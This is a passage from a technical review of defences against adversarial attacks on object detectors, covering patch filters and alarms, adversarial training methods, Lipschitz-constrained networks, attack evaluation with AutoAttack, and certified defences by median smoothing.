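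The evidence is limited to a single patch design. The patches lay on backgrounds without people, so a defence could black out too much of the image without hurting its score. Ad-YOLO gave almost no protection because it classified the patch as a person instead of a patch. Some other defences made the problem worse on particular detectors. With SSD, Z-Mask raised the score for false people from 3.0 to 12.0, and DIFFender raised it to 12.6. Zheng and colleagues did not report a separate test of wrong labels.

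Some attacks use image generators to make natural-looking patches, such as one that looks like a dog. Against one such attack, SAC's masks hardly overlapped with the patch, and AP was 73.5 with or without the defence. DIFFender lowered AP to 67.5. However, this patch did far less damage than a conventional one, which left AP at 36.6 without a defence. There was less accuracy to recover, so a small gain does not necessarily mean that a defence failed.

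Zheng and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches are harder to find because they differ from the patches the defences were trained on. As evidence, they report that retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their new dataset raised AP by 15.09 points on average across seven attacks. Earlier researchers had attributed the difficulty to the patches' fine, high-frequency detail, which they said closely resembles the surroundings, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between natural and conventional patches.

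Results vary widely around the average. On a patch design not in the training set, SAC improved from 4.2 to 71.3, while Ad-YOLO improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. SAC's poor rank in the main comparison may therefore reflect its training patches more than its method.

### Attackers who know the patch defence

Zheng and colleagues also attacked each defence using knowledge of how it works. They found SAC easy to bypass, although Liu and colleagues had measured a loss of only one point. Liu and colleagues placed one patch at random in each image and optimised it for that image, while Zheng and colleagues used patches that had to hide people across many images. A patch that works on many images is normally harder to make, so the difference in results is surprising, and neither study explains it.

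PAD remained relatively robust, but this may partly reflect a weaker attack. Zheng and colleagues could not calculate gradients through PAD's large segmentation model, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings, a less direct way to evade the defence. DIFFender was harder to attack than NutNet because its diffusion model adds randomness, which also complicates tests of diffusion filters for whole images.

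An attacker could defeat LGS just by using a smoother patch. Jedi and Z-Mask held up better in these tests. Zheng and colleagues argue that high entropy and strong activations make a patch effective, so an attacker who reduces them also weakens the attack. However, Jedi protected people poorly even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so its relative stability is of limited use.

### Alarms without repair

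Some defences report a suspected patch but do not alter the image. *X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) presents one for smart shopping carts, in which a camera and an object detector identify each product. A thief could put a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the detector draws the same bounding box but labels the bottle as milk.

X-Detect reclassifies the product in two ways. One part cuts the product out of its background, compares its distinctive points with those of ten reference pictures per class, and chooses the label by a vote among the seven closest. The other part blurs, sharpens, darkens or otherwise alters the whole scene, runs the original detector on each version, and adds up the probabilities for each class. If the new label differs from the detector's original label, X-Detect raises an alarm.

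Hofman and colleagues printed 17 patches and recorded 1,700 videos of products carrying them and as many harmless videos. In the table, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that raised an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless videos that did.

| Method | TPR, attacker knows the detector | FPR | TPR, attacker does not know the detector | FPR |
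| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-out product only | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| Altered scenes only | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| Both, with probabilities combined | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| Both, one after the other | 88% | 0% | 75% | 2% |
| SAC | 40% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Ad-YOLO | 13% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 2% false positive rate would produce 20 false alarms for every 1,000 honestly handled products a shop checks, and each could lead to an accusation of theft. Running the two parts in sequence keeps this rate lowest because the second part must confirm any alarm from the first.

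In the adaptive tests, the combined versions still caught at least 90% of successful attacks and raised no false alarms. Hofman and colleagues had to relax some of X-Detect's settings because their search otherwise found no patch that fooled both the detector and the alarm. That failed search shows only that this attack did not work, not that evading X-Detect is impossible, as they conclude. The comparison of distinctive points is hard to optimise with gradients, so another kind of search might do better.

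These experiments are an exception to the pattern that Kang and Baek describe. Hofman and colleagues required every attacked product to keep its bounding box, so a count monitor would have detected none of the thefts.

SpaNN looks for traces of the patch inside the detector instead of checking its output. It adds up the first layer's activity at each position, then marks the positions that exceed each of 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the maximum. For each threshold, it groups neighbouring marked positions and records four quantities: the number of groups, their average spread, the variation in that spread, and the number of marked positions. A small network uses these 80 values to decide whether the image contains a patch. A patch tends to produce dense areas of activity that persist as the threshold rises, whereas the activity in a clean image is more even.

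Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on patches that hide people from YOLOv2 and tested it on a natural-looking patch that also hides people. On INRIA, it classified 90.2% of images correctly when the attack succeeded and 92.1% when it failed. On the VOC dataset, the figures were 86.1% and 84.8%. The researchers plot the true and false positive rates as curves because both depend on the alarm threshold. If half the test images are clean, an accuracy of 90.2% means that the true positive rate is about 80 percentage points above the false positive rate. For example, SpaNN could catch 80% of attacks with no false alarms, or 85% with false alarms on 5% of clean images.

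SpaNN can detect a patch even if the boxes stay the same, so it does not depend on suppression. It also detects patches that make a classifier assign the wrong label, with about 97% accuracy on attacked and clean ImageNet photographs. Byrd Victorica and colleagues did not test patches that create false boxes.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained patches to hide people while avoiding SpaNN's alarm. As they gave more weight to avoiding the alarm, the patches' ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The same patches reduced Jedi's detection rate well below what its developers had reported for adaptive attacks, even though the patches were not designed to evade Jedi.

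## Adversarial training: from one loss to two

In its basic form, adversarial training changes a detector's weights rather than adding components such as patch filters or alarms, so the finished detector runs at its usual speed. However, it slows training and, in most experiments, lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### The min–max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues gave the standard form for classifiers:

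$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, usually PGD, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is an ordinary training step on the attacked images. Every batch needs a new attack, because perturbations computed for earlier weights may no longer fool the network. With ten PGD steps, each batch needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly 11 times as long.

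This formula does not include the number of detections. The errors that raise the loss $L$ determine which attacks the network learns to resist, and a detector's loss covers several kinds of error.

### What a detector's loss penalises

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, write the classification loss of SSD as a sum over two groups of default boxes:

$$L_{\mathrm{cls}}=-\sum_{i\in\mathrm{pos}}\log p_i(c_i)-\sum_{i\in\mathrm{neg}}\log p_i(\mathrm{background})$$

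Positive boxes match a real object of class $c_i$, and negative boxes match no object. A separate localisation loss measures how far each positive box is from the object's true position, and the total loss is the sum of the classification and localisation losses.

Suppose a positive box on a pedestrian has a probability of 0.8 for "person", which adds 0.22 to the classification loss. If an attack lowers that probability to 0.05, the box adds 3.00, whether the lost probability goes to "background", which suppresses the pedestrian, or to "kite", which mislabels it. A negative box also adds 3.00 if its probability for "background" falls to 0.05, which can create a false box. Displaced boxes raise the localisation loss. An attack that maximises the total loss can therefore cause any of these four failures, and training on the attacked images penalises all of them.

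Increasing both losses at once is difficult because they often require different changes to the image. Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of the two losses and found that they differed in size and often in direction. Suppose that raising one colour value by a step increases the classification loss by 3 and lowers the localisation loss by 1. PGD on the sum of the losses raises the value, since the total goes up by 2, but this weakens the attack on localisation. The opposite may happen at another pixel, so the attacked image is a compromise between the two attacks.

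Zhang and Wang also attacked a single photograph from many random starting points, using one of the two losses each time, and plotted the resulting images. The groups of images produced by the two losses only partly overlapped.

### Attack each loss, keep the worse image

Zhang and Wang's solution was to keep the losses apart during the attack and bring them together afterwards. Their algorithm treats each batch as follows:

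1. Add random noise within the budget to every image.
2. Change each colour value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the classification loss, then pull the image back inside the budget.
3. Do the same from the same starting image with the localisation loss.
4. Calculate the total loss on both versions and keep the one with the larger total.
5. Update the weights on the images kept.

Both attacks take only one step, which keeps training affordable. In the notation of the min–max formula, the inner maximum now runs over a smaller set:

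$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\bar x\,\in\,S_{\mathrm{cls}}\cup S_{\mathrm{loc}}}L(\theta,\bar x,y)$$

$S_{\mathrm{cls}}$ contains the images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, and $S_{\mathrm{loc}}$ those that maximise the localisation loss.

They trained SSD detectors on about 16,000 images from the VOC dataset and tested them on 4,952 others, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255. The table gives mAP. DAG is the mislabelling attack by Xie and colleagues, and RAP combines a classification and a localisation loss to disrupt region proposals.

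| Attack used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Sum of both losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| The worse of the two images | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

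Training on the sum, the most direct adaptation of the classifier method, gave the lowest clean score. Keeping the worse image scored highest, or within half a point of the highest, against every attack. It also helped other detector designs, including YOLOv3, whose mAP under the DAG attack rose from 0.1 to 27.6.

Even so, the detector lost a third of its clean accuracy, and its score under attack stayed below 32 except against RAP. If we treat accuracy on a mixed stream of images as a weighted average of clean and attacked accuracy, which is only roughly true of mAP, the adversarially trained detector beats the standard one only when the classification attack affects more than 47% of the images. An operator might still accept the loss, because an attacker can choose the moment when a failure does most harm, but it isn't worthwhile for a car that is attacked once a year, since the detector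 would be less accurate every day.

On COCO, which has 80 classes instead of 20, adversarial training lowered the clean score from 39.8 to 27.8 and raised the score under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5. Small objects and objects that look alike remained difficult.

Zhang and Wang's study does not fit Kang and Baek's claim that developers validated adversarial training only against suppression attacks. The standard detector made errors besides missing objects, and one of the test attacks, DAG, is designed to cause wrong labels. But Zhang and Wang measured only mAP, so their results don't show which errors the training fixed.

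Dong and colleagues later examined the detections of a model trained this way. Under attack, its boxes stayed fairly close to the objects, but its classifications suffered more. The model was also less confident. Among boxes scoring at least 0.3, the typical confidence was about 0.7 on clean images and 0.6 on attacked ones. A strict confidence threshold would therefore remove many correct boxes even on clean images, and a count monitor calibrated on a standard detector could wrongly flag the lower count as suppression.

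### Balancing objects and classes

An attack on the total loss can leave some objects untouched. If nine of the ten matched boxes in a picture are on pedestrians and one is on a dog, the pedestrians have 90% of the weight in the average loss. The attack can also keep raising the loss on an object that the detector already gets wrong, because the loss has no upper limit.

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, changed the loss used for the attack to correct both problems. Their class-wise loss first averages within each class and then across the $C$ classes in the picture:

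$$L_C=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\left(\hat l_{\mathrm{cls},j}+\hat l_{\mathrm{loc},j}\right)$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of matched boxes of class $c$, so the pedestrians and the dog now count equally. The hats mean that each loss is capped, at 6 in these experiments. A classification loss of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.25% for the right class. The attack gains nothing by raising an object's loss above the cap.

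Zhang and Wang had not published their code, so Pin-Chun Chen and colleagues wrote their own version for the comparison. They also tested an object-wise variant, which has the caps but no averaging by class. The table gives mAP under ten-step PGD with a budget of 8.

| Training | VOC clean | VOC, classification attack | VOC, localisation attack | COCO clean | COCO, classification attack | COCO, localisation attack |
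| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Zhang and Wang's method, re-implemented | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Class-wise | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

Averaging by class made no difference on VOC, where most images contain few classes, but helped on COCO, where images are more crowded. The gains over the re-implementation are small, except for a gain of about five points in clean accuracy on VOC.

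The object-wise variant attacks both losses together, which Zhang and Wang had found harmful, yet on VOC it did slightly better than their method. Some of the harm may therefore come from single objects with very large losses, rather than from the two losses' gradients pointing in different directions.

The detector's robustness still varied widely between classes, although the training was meant to make it equal. Under the class-wise attack on VOC, the class-aware detector had an mAP of 19.9, but its AP was 43.5 for cars, 8.7 for cats and 3.3 for cows, which it could hardly detect.

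Chen and colleagues also developed a faster version of the training. It repeats each batch four times and uses each pass through the network to update both the weights and the perturbation, so the attack needs no separate passes.

### Small attacks as extra training data

Adversarial training can raise a detector's accuracy on clean images, as Xiangning Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*. Their method, Det-AdvProp, uses Zhang and Wang's rule of keeping the worse image. Unlike Zhang and Wang's method, it also trains on the clean image, uses a tiny budget of 1 out of 255 in most experiments, and keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images.

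Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread. Attacked images have a different mean and spread from clean ones, so shared statistics would suit neither. Det-AdvProp keeps a second set of statistics for attacked images and discards it after training. The finished detector is the same size and speed as a standard one, but training takes about three times as long.

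Across six sizes of the EfficientDet detector, the method raised mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) by 0.3 to 0.8 points on clean COCO images. The gain was 0.8 to 2.7 points on images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and snow. Zhang and Wang's training at the same small budget lowered the clean-image mAP of the mid-sized EfficientDet-D3 by only 1.5 points, from 46.8 to 45.3. The large losses on VOC and COCO therefore come from training at a budget of 8, and part of the loss in clean accuracy depends on how strong an attack the detector is meant to resist.

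The gains may not hold under deliberate attacks, which Xiangning Chen and colleagues did not test. The detector also runs with the statistics for clean images, which differ from those of an attacked image.

On clean images, detectors trained with Det-AdvProp and a set of standard image alterations lost less mAP to missed objects and wrong labels at all six detector sizes, but lost more to false boxes on the background at four of the six. These changes are small, mostly under 0.3 points, but they show that mAP can rise even as one type of error increases.

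### Separate weights for clean and attacked images

Dong and colleagues traced the drop in clean accuracy to a conflict between clean and attacked images. They took a detector trained by Zhang and Wang's method, trained it a little further on a batch of clean images, and measured the loss on a batch of attacked ones. The loss rose for most images. When they instead trained the detector on attacked images and tested it on clean ones, the loss rose even more.

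Their detector, RobustDet, uses different weights for different images. A small network, the discriminator, looks at the image first and outputs $M$ probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$. Each adapted layer holds $M$ sets of weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and mixes them in these proportions:

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

A clean photograph might use 90% of one set and 10% of another, and an attacked one might do the reverse. A second version of RobustDet must also reconstruct the clean image from its internal features, which discourages it from relying on details that a perturbation can change.

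| Detector | VOC clean | VOC, classification attack | VOC, localisation attack | COCO clean | COCO, classification attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 42.0 | 0.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 36.0 | 20.0 |

By the same rough calculation, RobustDet does better than a standard detector once attacks affect about 5% of images, while the threshold for Zhang and Wang's model is 47%. Reconstruction helped on VOC but not on COCO, perhaps because the network was too small to reconstruct scenes with 80 kinds of object.

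The comparison with earlier methods is not quite fair because Dong and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean images, while Zhang and Wang trained theirs from scratch. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because Pin-Chun Chen and colleagues also started from a trained detector and still reached only 46.6 on clean VOC images with Zhang and Wang's method. Scores under DAG are less reliable, since the three groups evidently ran attacks of very different strength. A standard SSD scored 0.3 in Zhang and Wang's study, 4.9 in Dong and colleagues' and 29.1 in Pin-Chun Chen and colleagues'.

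A more serious concern is that an attacker can also try to fool the discriminator. If an attacked image passes for a clean one, the detector uses the wrong weights. Dong and colleagues anticipated this and added a loss term that trains the discriminator to keep its outputs for clean and attacked images well apart. Without that term, mAP under the classification attack dropped from 41.5 to 37.3. But the attacks in their comparison target the detector's losses, and an attack that also targeted the discriminator could do more damage.

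*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) cites later work by Li, Chen and Hu (2025) which suggests that the discriminator helps mainly against strong perturbations. This is plausible because a weak perturbation is harder to tell from a clean image.

Most detectors contain a backbone, a network first trained to classify images, which supplies the features for detection. Li, Chen and Hu took the simpler approach of starting from a backbone trained on attacked images. According to Winter and colleagues, this made the detector much more robust without changing its architecture.

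Xiangning Chen and colleagues had reached a less hopeful conclusion about backbones. They built detectors from classifiers that had become more accurate and more resistant to natural corruption through special training, in one case with adversarial images. After fine-tuning on COCO, the detectors had lost almost all of this advantage. The tests measured resistance to noise and blur rather than to attacks, so both findings can be true.

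### Mixing attacks with different aims

A detector trained against one attack may remain weak against another. Winter and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on VOC images altered by recent attacks. EBAD and CAA are designed to cause wrong labels. OSFD distorts the detector's internal features without targeting a particular error, and PhantomSponges adds the same pattern to every image to create false boxes while keeping the real ones. Winter and colleagues included no attack designed to make objects vanish, because they found no recent one with available code. This bias in the choice of attacks is the opposite of the one Kang and Baek describe.

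They also measured failures separately. Their AP<sub>loc</sub> is AP with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label does not lower it. Their classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly:

$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{\sum_c TP_c}{N_{\mathrm{objects}}}$$

A missed object lowers CSR just as a wrong label does, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. The two metrics are most useful together, because when AP<sub>loc</sub> stays steady and CSR falls, the detector still finds objects but mislabels them.

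EBAD removed most of an ordinary YOLOv3's accuracy but left most of its boxes. With a budget of 50, AP<sub>loc</sub> fell from 79.6 to 64.0, while CSR fell from 85.8 to 41.7 and mAP from 75.8 to 18.1. The attack is explicitly designed to produce wrong labels, so this result agrees with Kang and Baek's view of when such failures occur, but it also means that defences could have been tested under this condition.

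The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3 after fine-tuning on different images.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean | EBAD (wrong labels), budget 50 | OSFD (no particular error) | PhantomSponges (false boxes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| EBAD, budget 50 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
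| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images added 11 points against EBAD and barely reduced performance elsewhere. Winter and colleagues conclude that the best training set mixes strong attacks with different aims, such as one that disturbs positions and one that disturbs labels. With equal shares of the two attacks, CSR under EBAD was 73.7, compared with 46.2 after fine-tuning on clean images, and AP<sub>loc</sub> rose from 62.9 to 72.5. Adversarial training can therefore correct the labels of objects that the detector still locates under attack.

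The benefit of training on the mixture carried over less well to false boxes. The mixture raised mAP under PhantomSponges by 3.5 points, while training on PhantomSponges itself raised it by 9.1. Part of that difference may be memorisation, because a detector can easily learn to ignore one fixed pattern. Winter and colleagues did not add PhantomSponges to a mixture, which would have been the natural next test.

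These scores look far better than Zhang and Wang's, with about 70 mAP under attack and a loss of only three points on clean images, probably because the attacks were easier. Winter and colleagues appear to have made the test images once, on the original detectors, and reused them for every trained version. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised mAP under a milder version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7, which would be surprising if the attack had been adapted to the new weights. The detector trained on strong EBAD images also scored higher under the milder version (70.0) than on clean images (68.7). The ranking of training sets may still hold, but the figures don't measure robustness to an attacker who has the detectors' new weights.

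The same reservation applies to their advice to train only on attacked images. When they replaced three quarters of the CAA images with clean ones, the detector gained about two points on clean images, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

Winter and colleagues left out patches, as did the other training studies above. Training at a budget of 8 exposes a detector only to slight changes, so we can infer little from these results about robustness to patches.

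### Limiting how far the scores can move

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, approach the problem through the network's architecture. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if a small change in the input can never cause more than $K$ times that change in the output:

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\le K\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 can enlarge a change by up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times, whereas ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot enlarge it at all. LipSSD is an SSD detector whose convolutional layers have a constant of 1 by construction. These layers also preserve the size of most signals, because a network that shrank everything would be stable but hard to train.

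Suppose the constant for the whole classifier is 1 and the ℓ2 budget is 2. An attack can then change the gap between the raw scores for "person" and "background" by at most 2√2 ≈ 2.8. If the gap starts out larger than that, no attack within the budget can turn the pedestrian into background. The same limit applies to any other misclassification the attacker wants, such as turning the pedestrian into a kite or an empty box into a person.

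Lébé and colleagues do not offer this as a guarantee for the detector. One pooling layer has a constant of 3, the part of the network that positions the boxes is unconstrained, and non-maximum suppression complicates any proof about the final list of detections.

The constraint also makes it harder to separate similar classes, which lowers accuracy. A training parameter $\tau$, which multiplies the scores before the loss, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A score lead of 0.5 over one rival class gives a probability of 62% when $\tau$ is 1 and over 99% when $\tau$ is 10. With a high $\tau$, small leads are enough to give a low loss, so the detector becomes more accurate but its predictions are easier to push across the decision boundary.

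The method works with or without adversarial training. On VOC, the combination scored up to 15 points higher than an adversarially trained SSD under attacks that neither was trained on. On KITTI and on LARD, another safety-critical dataset, Lébé and colleagues report better robustness while keeping most of the clean accuracy. They test separate attacks that cause vanishing objects, false boxes and wrong labels, and theirs is one of the few studies of training methods designed to cover all three.

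Their budgets are hard to compare with those of the earlier studies. In a 300-by-300 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to change every colour value by about one step out of 255. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8 at every pixel has an ℓ2 size of about 16, eight times the ℓ2 budget.

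## Certification at a fixed budget: the strongest attack and median smoothing

A detector's score under attack depends on how well the attack searches for a damaging image, as a standard SSD's widely differing scores under the DAG attack showed. Certification is supposed to replace these scores with a firm statement of what a detector can withstand at a given budget, but researchers use the word for two procedures whose results err in opposite directions.

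### Upper and lower bounds

Let $M(\delta)$ be the detector's score, such as mAP, when the attacker adds the perturbation $\delta$. The detector's true robustness at budget $\varepsilon$ is the lowest score that any allowed perturbation can cause. Nobody can try them all, so this number is usually unknown, but it lies between two numbers that researchers can calculate:

$$M_{\mathrm{certified}}\;\le\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}M(\delta)\;\le\;M_{\mathrm{attack}}$$

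The score under an actual attack is an upper bound on the detector's worst-case score within the attack budget. If the strongest attack tried lowers mAP from 50 to 30, the worst case is at most 30, and a better attack might lower mAP to 10. A formal certificate gives a lower bound. For example, it might prove that no attack within the budget can push mAP below 5, even if the true worst case is 25.

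Kang and Baek call the upper bound "empirical certification", but most researchers use the term differently. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reserves "certification" for a provable lower bound that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The difference matters because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes, many defences without a guarantee seemed robust until someone improved the attack.

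Neither bound depends on objects disappearing, as long as the score is one that also registers other failures, such as mAP.

### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, looked for reasons why PGD makes some classifiers seem more robust than they are. One is its fixed step size. Large steps overshoot the most damaging image, while small ones may never get near it. Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs:

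1. The first step is 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range of a colour value.
2. Each later step also continues part of the previous movement, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.
3. At fixed checkpoints, the program halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the highest loss has not improved and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint.
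4. After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best image found so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. The search therefore ranges widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The user chooses only the number of steps.

The other reason is the loss. If a classifier gives the right class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual classification loss is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This can happen without any gain in robustness. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by ten changes none of its decisions, but it turns a lead of 2 over a single rival class into a lead of 20. The rival's probability drops from 12% to about two in a billion. Croce and Hein found a published classifier whose gradients had almost all vanished in this way. When they divided its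 raw scores by a constant, the same PGD attack worked much better.

They proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the raw score of the right class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is right, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Scores of 100, 60 and 20 give the same result.

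Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 classifiers. With the usual loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD lowered this to 54.00%. APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

AutoAttack, their test suite, combines both versions of APGD with two existing attacks. One of these, Square Attack, queries the classifier 5,000 times instead of using gradients. An image counts as robust only if every attack in the suite fails. The researchers ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found a lower accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 classifiers the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend the suite as a minimal test for new defences, not a definitive one.

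AutoAttack does not carry over directly to detectors. A classifier fails when its top label is wrong, but a detector can miss one pedestrian and still find nine others. Its DLR loss uses one list of class scores per image, whereas a detector produces a list for each of thousands of boxes and also predicts their positions. Kang and Baek ran APGD on detectors with the same suppression-oriented loss they used for PGD, and left the complete AutoAttack suite to future work. A comparable suite for detectors would need separate searches for missing objects, false boxes, wrong labels and displaced boxes, and would report the lowest mAP that any search reached.

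### Checking for misleading gradients

Some defences make gradients useless without making the network more robust, a problem called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. The rounding in JPEG compression can have this effect, because the gradient of a rounded value is almost always zero, and PGD then finds nothing even if damaging images exist. Four checks can reveal the problem:

- More steps should not reduce the damage, because the attack can always keep the best image found so far.
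- A larger budget should not reduce the damage, because every image allowed at a budget of 4 is also allowed at 8.
- An attack that uses the detector's own gradients should do at least as much damage as perturbations made on another model.
- With an unlimited budget, the score should fall to about zero, because the attacker could replace the photograph with a blank image.

The first two checks are strictly valid only for the loss that the attack optimises. Extra PGD steps can keep lowering the sum of the confidence scores while mAP, which ignores the size of the scores, rises. The longer attack will then look weaker even though its gradients are sound. On Kang and Baek's spiking detector, for instance, APGD with 100 steps lowered mAP slightly less than PGD with ten. An evaluator can avoid this error by reporting the lowest mAP across all attacks and step counts, rather than the mAP under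 the nominally strongest attack.

### From a majority vote to a median

A lower bound requires a different approach. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound for classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and returning the most common label. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), this made it possible to certify classifiers of ImageNet photographs, which had been too large for other methods.

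The method works because a small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes, more than half. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size below the radius $R$ can then change the result. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, give the radius as

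$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from the mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. A share of 92.5% corresponds to 1.44 standard deviations, so with $\sigma$ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36.

A box coordinate is a number rather than a vote. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, which they describe as the first certified defence for object detectors, therefore had to find a way to combine the coordinates from many noisy copies. (This is Ping-yeh Chiang, who also led the classifier tests of LGS and watermarking.)

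The obvious choice is the mean, but its guarantee is weak. If the coordinate can lie anywhere between $l$ and $u$ and its mean over the noisy copies is $g(x)$, then for every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$

$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)\le g(x+\delta)\le l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta+\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \eta=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right)$$

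Suppose the image is 400 pixels wide and the left edge of a pedestrian's box is at pixel 200 in every noisy copy. Then $\eta$ is 0. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.36, the bounds are pixels 30 and 370, which is nearly the whole image. The formula uses only the mean and the range, so it gives the same bounds when the edge is at 0 in half the copies and at 400 in the other half. The bounds are also lopsided when the mean is near a side of the image. For example, a mean of 40 gives bounds of about 1 and 225.

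Chiang and colleagues used the median instead. Let $h_p(x)$ be the $p$-th percentile of the coordinate over the noisy copies. Their lemma states that, for every perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$,

$$h_{\underline p}(x)\le h_p(x+\delta)\le h_{\overline p}(x),\qquad \underline p=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),\quad \overline p=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

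For the median, $p$ is 0.5 and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0. The ratio $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is 0.36 / 0.25 = 1.44, so the bounds are approximately the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the coordinate on the unattacked image.

The proof turns the coordinate back into a vote:

1. Choose a position $\Lambda$ so that the edge lies at $\Lambda$ or to its left in 92.5% of the noisy copies.
2. Whether the edge lies there is a yes-or-no question, so the result for classifiers applies. If the share of copies answering "yes" is $q$, the attack can lower $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$.
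3. Before the attack, $\Phi^{-1}(0.925)$ is 1.44. Subtracting 1.44 leaves 0, which corresponds to a share of 50%.
4. At least half of the copies therefore still have the edge at $\Lambda$ or to its left after the attack, so the median cannot be to the right of $\Lambda$.

The same argument in the other direction gives the lower bound. If every copy has the edge at pixel 200, both bounds are 200. If the positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the median can move by at most 1.44 × 5 = 7.2 pixels.

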